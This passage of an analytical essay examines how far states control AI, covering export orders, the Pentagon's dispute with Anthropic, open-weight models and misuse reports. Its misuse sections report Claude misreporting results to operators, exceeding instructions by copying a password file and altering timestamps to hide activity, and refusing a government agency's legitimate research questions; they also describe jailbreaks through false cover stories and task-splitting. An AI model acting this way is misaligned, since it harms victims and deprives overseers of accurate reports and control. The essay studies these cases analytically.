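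Chip production is even more concentrated than chip ownership. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, though Google's own designs provide around three quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

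Governments can use these narrow points because each company needs permission to export. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China, partly because the United States urged it not to. Export controls work slowly because buyers keep the chips they already have, but the gap widens as other countries buy newer ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubles every nine months. A country that had to keep its present machines for three years while others followed the trend would end up with a sixteenth of their performance. In practice, such a country would try to make its own chips, as China does with Huawei's Ascend series, although Chinese factories have had to use older lithography machines.

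Most governments control none of these chokepoints. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that 90% of India's AI compute runs on American servers, with chips made in Taiwan. It also describes how Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink there. Ukraine could not make him change his mind. In 2026, by contrast, the satellite company Planet Labs agreed to a White House request to withhold images of the war zone around Iran.

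Gupta concludes that providers answer to their home governments and that other governments have no equivalent standing. She argues for new rules in the essay and picked her examples to support her case. But if she is even roughly right, the control premise overstates how much control states in general have. It would fit the United States and China fairly well, and perhaps the few other countries, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, that control a chokepoint in the supply chain.

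### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its newest AI models worldwide. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

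The legal power came from export control, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. American law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone to ensure compliance instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

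The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company said that the letter gave no details and that it had received only spoken evidence. In a demonstration it reviewed, the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Officials may have known more than they told the company, so Anthropic's account alone does not show that they acted on weak evidence.

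The export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying he was withdrawing them after his department's Bureau of Industry and Security evaluated the "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching people who should not have them. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Access returned from 1 July.

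This is very good evidence for the state-centred view. A government that did not own the models, the chips or the company cut off access to the models for every customer in the world, including customers its order did not cover. It then seems to have obtained changes to the models in return for restoring access.

However, some features of the case made this unusually easy. Anthropic had not published the models' weights, so everyone who used them depended on servers where Anthropic could cut off access. The company was American and chose to obey at once. The models did nothing to stay available, so the order tested whether a company would obey its government but not whether a model would obey the company.

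### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government wanted tighter safeguards on Fable 5 than Anthropic had put in place, but in a longer dispute with the company it wanted looser ones. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

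On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

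Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March the department formally issued its designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the use of each in a separate court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
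|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may compromise a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful, permanently blocked | 25 September: upheld by two judges to one |
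| Position in late November | Blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing undecided |

The August and September rulings conflict less than they seem to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it, because the statute the appeals court applied defines risk more broadly. The majority thought a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

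The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The appeals court's majority found no link between the criticism and the designation, and thought the department had acted because contract negotiations failed. The appeals court also considered the war with Iran. In April, it weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

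The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying, a week after Lin's decision, that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The second designation was still in force at that point, so his statement did not necessarily defy the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

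The department had a good deal of power here, mostly because it could take its business elsewhere. Gupta notes that OpenAI stepped in within hours of the break with Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that by June the department had moved about two thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors. Even Lin's ruling, which struck down the attempt to drive others away from Anthropic, left the department free to choose another supplier.

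But the government did not get what it had asked for. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the work. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so it is still unknown whether an American government can force a company to hand over a model on the government's terms. Gupta thinks the dispute demonstrates the "strategic gravity of the home state". That seems about right, since the pressure on Anthropic was strong but did not amount to command. A court, also part of the state, was one reason the pressure was not stronger.

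Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, urged the appeals court on 20 October to reconsider its 25 September ruling, which upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned no company could keep its promises about safe development if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the ruling's logic might extend to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off the government for not paying its bills. If these lawyers and former officials are right, the state's authority over AI companies has grown, and the state could use it to remove safeguards as well as to demand them.

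### Export controls on China

Chip export controls have a longer record than either Anthropic case. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to begin requiring a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips, such as the H800, that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover these chips, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20.

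The US government then tightened its policy before loosening it. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 as well. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. Meanwhile Chinese officials, citing security concerns, discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so both governments were trying to influence the same sales.

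Smugglers also get around the controls. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide the trade and little is known about it. Epoch excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

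The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI compute passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026. The central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be about 1% of that. These chips would matter much more to China, which has a far smaller stock, and most of all to a single company that got a large share of them. Epoch points out that Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which lets them use chips without bringing them into China.

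These facts weaken the idea that the American government can decide who has advanced chips, but they weaken the control premise much less. A smuggled chip ends up in a data centre whose owner is under another government's authority. It would be a counterexample to the premise if no government could find or coerce its owner, and neither the smuggling estimates nor the criminal case concerns such an owner.

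Each time the government set a limit on chip exports, Nvidia designed a product to fit just under it. The government later let Nvidia sell stronger chips in return for money. An analyst who expects firms and governments to bargain could predict this more easily than one who treats companies as arms of the state.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In the cases so far, governments worked through law and contracts, but Iran has used force. During its war with the United States, which began in February 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates with drones. Gupta, writing on 1 June, calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets, claiming that they made an effective contribution to military action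 against it. "Effective contribution to military action" is part of the test in the laws of war for whether an object is a lawful target. Gupta considers the claim legally arguable.

The strikes support the part of the control premise that concerns coercive force. Amazon owned the buildings, the Gulf governments had authority over the land, and the United States had by far the strongest military of the countries involved, yet none of them prevented the damage. A state with almost no advanced chips could still take computing power away from others. A state-centred analyst would expect this, but ownership data alone would not show it, because Epoch's ownership estimates leave out where the chips are.

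A strike of this kind may not amount to control over AI, since Iran could damage the machines but could not use them or choose what ran on them. A cloud company can also hold copies of a model in several countries, so destroying one site may not stop the model. To shut down an AI model by force, a government would need to know where every copy was running and be able to reach all of them. The Gulf strikes are not evidence that anyone could do that outside their own territory.

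### Models that nobody can recall

The Fable 5 order worked because Anthropic kept the weights private. Many developers publish theirs, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models without permission. Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw them afterwards. Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the control premise today.

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds and a government permanently withdraws a closed model because of a dangerous ability, with an order like the one in June, an open-weight model will probably have a similar ability about four months later. The government could not recall that model by ordering a company to withdraw it, but it could use the four months to fix vulnerable software or warn hospitals.

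Researchers measure the lag with general tests of ability, so an open model might trail by more or less on the one skill that worries a government. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, which may be stronger. A state also keeps some influence over open models before their release. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, and Beijing could order those companies to stop publishing the weights of new models, just as Washington stopped Anthropic from serving Fable 5 to foreigners.

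Running a model with published weights also requires hardware. In November 2026 Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. The largest open models need servers that cost far more than a laptop, and running thousands of copies at once would take a data centre, whose owner a government can usually identify. Publishing weights therefore weakens control over a model much more than control over its large-scale use. This gives the premise only partial support, because some people could do serious harm with a few copies.

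### What the American government can find out

A government can withdraw a dangerous system only if it knows about the danger. The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents. The Californian and New York laws mentioned earlier cover only the most serious incidents.

The federal government has a body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its budget is small. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. Colossus alone cost about 700 times as much. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which got Fable 5 switched off in an evening. The department therefore has great power to stop models but rather little money to find out which ones it should stop.

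On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord meant to improve oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

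It is too early to judge either. An external auditor could tell the government a lot if it had full access to the companies and could publish its findings. But a company that broke its promise would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Some companies may take that anger seriously after the events of February 2026, though a firm that fears being singled out has a reason to withhold bad news.

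### Stopping a model, directing it and knowing what it does

The control premise does not distinguish between the power to stop a model, the power to direct it and knowledge of what it is doing. The evidence for the power to stop is strong where a known company runs a closed model under a capable government. The June order is the best example. Companies have also stopped their own systems, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. The evidence is weak for open-weight models and for any government that would have to give orders to a foreign company.

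Directing a model is harder. In the Pentagon case, neither side disputed that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual. Once Claude was on the department's networks, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

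The department did not feel fully in charge either. According to Steptoe, it worried that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could never reach the model after delivery. As evidence, the court cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic helped fix the problem when it heard about it. The refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic had chosen, but neither the company nor the agency wanted them in that setting.

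This fits poorly with the view of AI as a tool. The government was in effect arguing that it could own the computers, hold the contract and give the orders, and still not be sure that the system would obey. Defenders of that view can correctly reply that every refusal results from choices Anthropic made in training. But Lin's order also lists among the undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that this risk grows when the models act with little supervision. Training therefore gives a company influence over a model, but neither the company nor its customer can be sure the model will do exactly what they want.

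The evidence is weakest on what companies and governments know about deployed models. Anthropic could not observe the military's use of its model. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which does not suggest that it understood Claude. During the June order, Anthropic and the Commerce Department seem to have disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was, and outsiders had no independent test to settle the matter.

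The control premise is well supported as a claim about who can cut off access to the leading closed models at the end of 2026, at least for the United States. It has much less support if "control" means being able to predict what those models will do. None of these cases could show whether a government or a company can stop a model that is working to avoid being stopped, because the resistance in every case came from people.

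## Records of misuse and of AI in conflict between states

The record claim is that the serious harm AI has done so far comes mostly from misuse and interstate competition. Much of the evidence for it comes from the companies that sell the models, which can monitor what their customers do. Anthropic has published several reports on the worst misuse it has found, and these leave little doubt that people have used AI to do deliberate harm on a large scale. It is harder to tell how often a state was responsible. In the bigger operations, the AI also did so much of the work that "tool" seems an odd word for it.

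### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

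The hackers had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A person typed in each target, and Claude mapped the network, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Claude needed a person's approval to use that code, to go deeper into the network with stolen passwords, and to take data out.

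Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but that figure depends a good deal on what one counts. In the company's example of a break-in, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and the operator for 2–10 minutes; in its example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and the operator for 5–20 minutes. Measured by time, people did only about 3–5% of the work in these examples. But they picked the targets and approved the main steps, so they made most of the decisions that would matter in a prosecution.

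Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes it reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Only Anthropic attributed the operation to China. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it came without indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other investigators recognise an attacker. Anthropic's own wording has since softened, from "a Chinese state-sponsored group" in November 2025 to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026. The later wording is probably more accurate. Anthropic could see what the hackers typed, but linking their accounts to a government takes other evidence, and it published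 none. So the case is good evidence of intentional harm and somewhat weaker evidence of harm by a state.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The best-documented case is an attack on a state in which no other state seems to have been involved. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered the hacker's records, so the evidence doesn't depend on an AI company's account of its customers. According to Check Point Research, the records contain 1,088 prompts from the hacker, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt.

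The hacker took tax, civil registry and vehicle records as well as patient files. An early press account, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), put the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of these records must be duplicates or belong to companies or to people who have died. Two of the eight bodies that Gambit named at that stage contradicted it, with the national electoral institute saying it had found no unauthorized access and the state of Jalisco saying that only federal networks had been affected. Nobody yet knew what the hacker had done with the data, if anything. Gambit has not identified the hacker but does not think a foreign government was involved.

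Anthropic said that the hacker kept probing until Claude complied, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. OpenAI said that its tools had refused to help. But Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from one of the intrusions and found that GPT models had processed the collected data and written it up in Spanish (Dragos' *AI in the Breach*). OpenAI's statement could still be true if it referred only to requests that looked malicious, since requests to summarise a file seldom do.

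Gambit announced $61 million of funding on the day it published its first findings, so it had a reason to make the breach sound dramatic. Dragos is a useful check because it plays the danger down. It thinks public discussion has sometimes amplified fear and hype, and that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems. But it was impressed by the speed of the work. The hacker's remote-control software went from basic to professional within two days, and Claude wrote a central attack script of 17,000 lines using techniques already public.

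### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven kinds: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. The table lists five of the cases.

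| Operation | Who, according to Anthropic | Targets | What the AI did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, apparently the group called Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Stolen mailboxes, drone software, over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
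| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Many companies, including about 200 customers of one software provider | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Over a terabyte from one firm, including millions of payment card records |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Looked for software flaws and gathered intelligence while its owners were away | Students' personal data and citizens' records |
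| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 entities, at least 14 of them breached | Helped to write attacks and managed other agents | 12–26 gigabytes, including details of party donors and members |
| GTG-15001 | A dating-app studio in China | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | Played more than 4,700 invented people | Users paid to chat with people who did not exist |

Anthropic made all these attributions itself, though outside sources partly support the first. Western governments had long linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and in July 2026 Microsoft described the same technique of infecting travellers' devices through hotel Wi-Fi.

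Only the Russian operation is clearly the work of a state. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation, but one of its students was still applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company, and it isn't clear whether any official gave the group orders. The others acted for money or for a political cause. Anthropic concludes that state hackers now differ from the rest mainly in what they want, since AI gives both the same abilities. That is awkward for the state-centred view, because Waltz concentrated on major states on the grounds that nobody else could match their capabilities. The September cases suggest that this is becoming less true of hacking.

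The state-centred view still holds fairly well for propaganda. The report describes nine influence operations, and most of what they published drew little or no real engagement. A French advertising company produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, apparently to very little effect. The operations reached their largest real audiences when state media carried the material by radio, satellite or television. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to write scripts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. AI made the text easier to produce, but reaching listeners still depended on owning a transmitter.

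Some of the cases are not misuse in the sense of intended harm. The five biological cases concern working scientists, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they meant to hurt anyone. One of them sought a grant to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. That knowledge could help people weaken such a virus or strengthen it. In the distillation cases, the harm falls mostly on Anthropic. It says that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, drew more than 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July 2026 through fraudulent accounts. A state-centred analyst could reasonably count this as interstate competition, because it helps Chinese firms catch up with American ones. But Anthropic includes it in a report on misuse because it breaks the company's terms of use.

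The company also has something to gain from what it publishes. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of the company's researchers announced his resignation over safety. Anthropic would therefore like to look vigilant, and it may not mind its models looking powerful. But the report also includes embarrassing details that a company interested only in advertising itself would probably have left out. In a few of the dating-app conversations, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but kept playing its part.

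### Who decides and who does the work

The September report strongly supports the idea that people are behind the harm. Anthropic found that humans had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as decisions about choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' work. It also found that giving agents more autonomy did not mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

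The attack on Monterrey's water utility, part of the Mexican breach, fits less neatly. The hacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. According to Dragos, Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the industrial control systems, judged it a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried long lists of likely passwords, but didn't get in. The hacker had shown no previous interest in industrial systems or real knowledge of them. So the AI chose the most dangerous thing to attack, although a person had chosen the victim and wanted to do harm.

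The tool framing seems right that the hacker is to blame for whatever Claude tried in the Monterrey utility's network, because the hacker set it loose there. But the framing is much less good at explaining what happened. Claude targeted the control systems because of its own reading of the network, so the hacker's aims would have been a poor guide for a utility trying to predict the attack.

Refusals also make "tool" a less apt word for AI, because an ordinary tool cannot refuse its user. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spyware aimed at people inside Iran, though its safeguards worked less well when the developer broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. As in the Pentagon case, the refusals came from the maker's choices and worked against the user.

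Misuse records also provide little evidence about whether AI agents do what they are told. Check Point Research describes Claude taking steps in the Mexican breach that the hacker had not asked for, such as copying a password file and altering timestamps to hide what it had done. A company would treat similar behaviour by its own agent as an unauthorized action, but a hacker would probably be pleased with it and have no reason to report it. An operation can therefore count as pure misuse even though the agent went well beyond its instructions.

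### AI in current wars

AI has also become part of ordinary military planning. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages (plans that combine aircraft, weapons and targets). Militaries have also used AI in operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

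The tasks for which the United States used AI all come before the decision to fire, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On paper, officers decided and AI advised, as Horowitz's comparison with electricity would suggest. The pace of the strikes makes it harder to judge whether this held in practice. The war began in February and the article appeared on 13 April, so the United States hit at least 180 targets a day on average. The total does not show how many of those targets an AI system had ranked, how long anyone spent checking them, or how many were mistakes. Outsiders can't easily find out, since even Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude.

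If officers began approving whatever the system ranked highest because they had no time to check, Barrett and colleagues would call it passive loss of control. This may not have happened in the Iran war, but the number of targets is not enough to rule it out.

On the other side of that war, Anthropic found someone linked to Iran using Claude to build handbooks for targeting American naval forces. The handbooks drew on public sources, including ship and aircraft transponder codes, commercial satellite images and the names of American personnel in military photo captions. Anthropic treated this as misuse and banned the account, but the work resembles what Foreign Policy describes on the American side. Anthropic's reports will naturally include more cases involving America's enemies than its armed forces, because those forces are Anthropic's customers. Counting the cases in such reports will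 therefore give a lopsided picture of which states use AI in war.

The Russian espionage group in the table targeted Ukraine. It scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. This is a clear case of competition between states, in which AI made an old kind of spying faster.

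A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on board could select targets, including people, and order the explosion with no human involved. The group trained the vision system on footage of combat in Ukraine and used a point in Donetsk for their demonstration strikes. Anthropic does not think the freelancers belonged to the Russian state, and it could not confirm their claim to have state funding. They had loaded code onto circuit boards and run the system in simulation, which is far short of using it at the front. Still, their design would remove the human decision to kill, and the control premise assumes that humans make such decisions.

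A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket, and got as far as a test flight. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. Anthropic blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, and by the time it banned the accounts, the cell had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude.

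### Whether AI might start a war

In all these examples, AI was used in a conflict that already existed. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examined six ways AI might lead to a major war and concluded in 2025 that it probably wouldn't. RAND is an American research institute that does much of its work for the military.

Several of the routes to war that people worry about are much older than AI. A government might attack because it expects to lose a military lead, or because it fears a rival is about to gain one. Leaders might be more willing to fight if they expected to lose machines instead of soldiers. Other routes depend more on the technology itself. A government might act on an AI system's confident but wrong advice, or automated systems on two sides might react to each other faster than people could intervene, much as trading programs seem to have done in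 the Flash Crash.

Some evidence bears on these routes, though none of it shows a war starting. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, used Claude to build software that ranks an enemy's radars and missile batteries in order of which to suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Better planning software could make a government think that an attack would succeed, though it could equally show that one would fail. There is more evidence for the route through bad advice. Governments already use AI to collect and analyse the intelligence on which they base decisions about war, and in the GTG-1002 campaign Claude repeatedly overstated its findings to its operators. Such errors waste a little of hackers' time, but in intelligence work they might lead a government to misjudge a rival's intentions. The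 next section covers tests of how models behave in simulated crises.

RAND's conclusion weakens the dominance claim, at least in part. If AI is unlikely to start a major war, interstate competition must be one of the main dangers for some other reason. Competition could make wars deadlier, or it could push companies and armies to use systems they don't yet understand. The second possibility is a loss-of-control risk.

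### Counting incidents by cause and intent

Public incident databases are meant to give a broader picture than any one company can. The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify those incidents under a scheme its researchers first developed for sorting risks described in academic papers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically picks out events from the news. It separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could.

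MIT's scheme is the most useful here because it codes cause and intent separately. The cause is human or AI, depending on which made the decision or took the action that led to the harm. The harm is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it was an unexpected one. Cases that are ambiguous or fit neither option go under "other".

These rules are sensible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they don't settle how to classify the Mexican breach. The hacker made the decision and Claude took 5,317 of the actions, so a coder could defend naming either as the cause. On intent, the theft of tax records was clearly expected, while the attempt on the water utility's control systems was not part of the hacker's plan but served the hacker's purposes. As agents take over more of the work in each operation, the number of incidents coded as caused by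 AI could rise sharply even if people were no less responsible than before. A defender of the state-centred view could rightly object to reading such a rise as a trend towards loss of control, but should also be wary of today's counts of human causes, which depend on the same choice by the coder.

The OECD's entry on the breach, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), shows another weakness. It dates from the first day of press coverage, and an AI system wrote the summary. The summary describes multiple hackers and an attack that ended in January, while the records that Gambit recovered point to one person who continued until mid-February. The database also counts the breach of nine agencies as one event, and it would count the dating-app fraud, which reached at least 25,000 people, as one too.

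Companies' own counts are larger, but they can't be used to compare causes. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Because of how the accounts were selected, every case is one of misuse. The study would exclude an agent that damaged its owner's files by mistake, however common such accidents were.

Some misuse is missing from the records too. Check Point Research found that every operation it described came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Hackers who are more careful, or who run open-weight models on their own machines, may not appear in any record. Failures inside AI companies can also stay private. Nobody knows which gap is larger, so the ratio of misuse to other causes in the public record could be too high or too low.

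A count would be more informative if it covered everything in a defined period, whether or not it looked alarming. Anthropic has done this once on a small scale, when it reviewed 30 days of biological work associated with institutions in hostile states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

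## Controlled tests of misuse, escalation and disobedience

Experiments let researchers see every attempt, including the failures, and give several models the same task, which records of misuse don't allow. Researchers have now run experiments on misuse, escalation and disobedience. The misuse tests mostly measure what AI makes possible, while the other tests measure what a model does when it has several options.

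### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most careful misuse experiment found no clear effect from access to AI models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to teach themselves techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

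The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

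The other measurements suggest a small benefit. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

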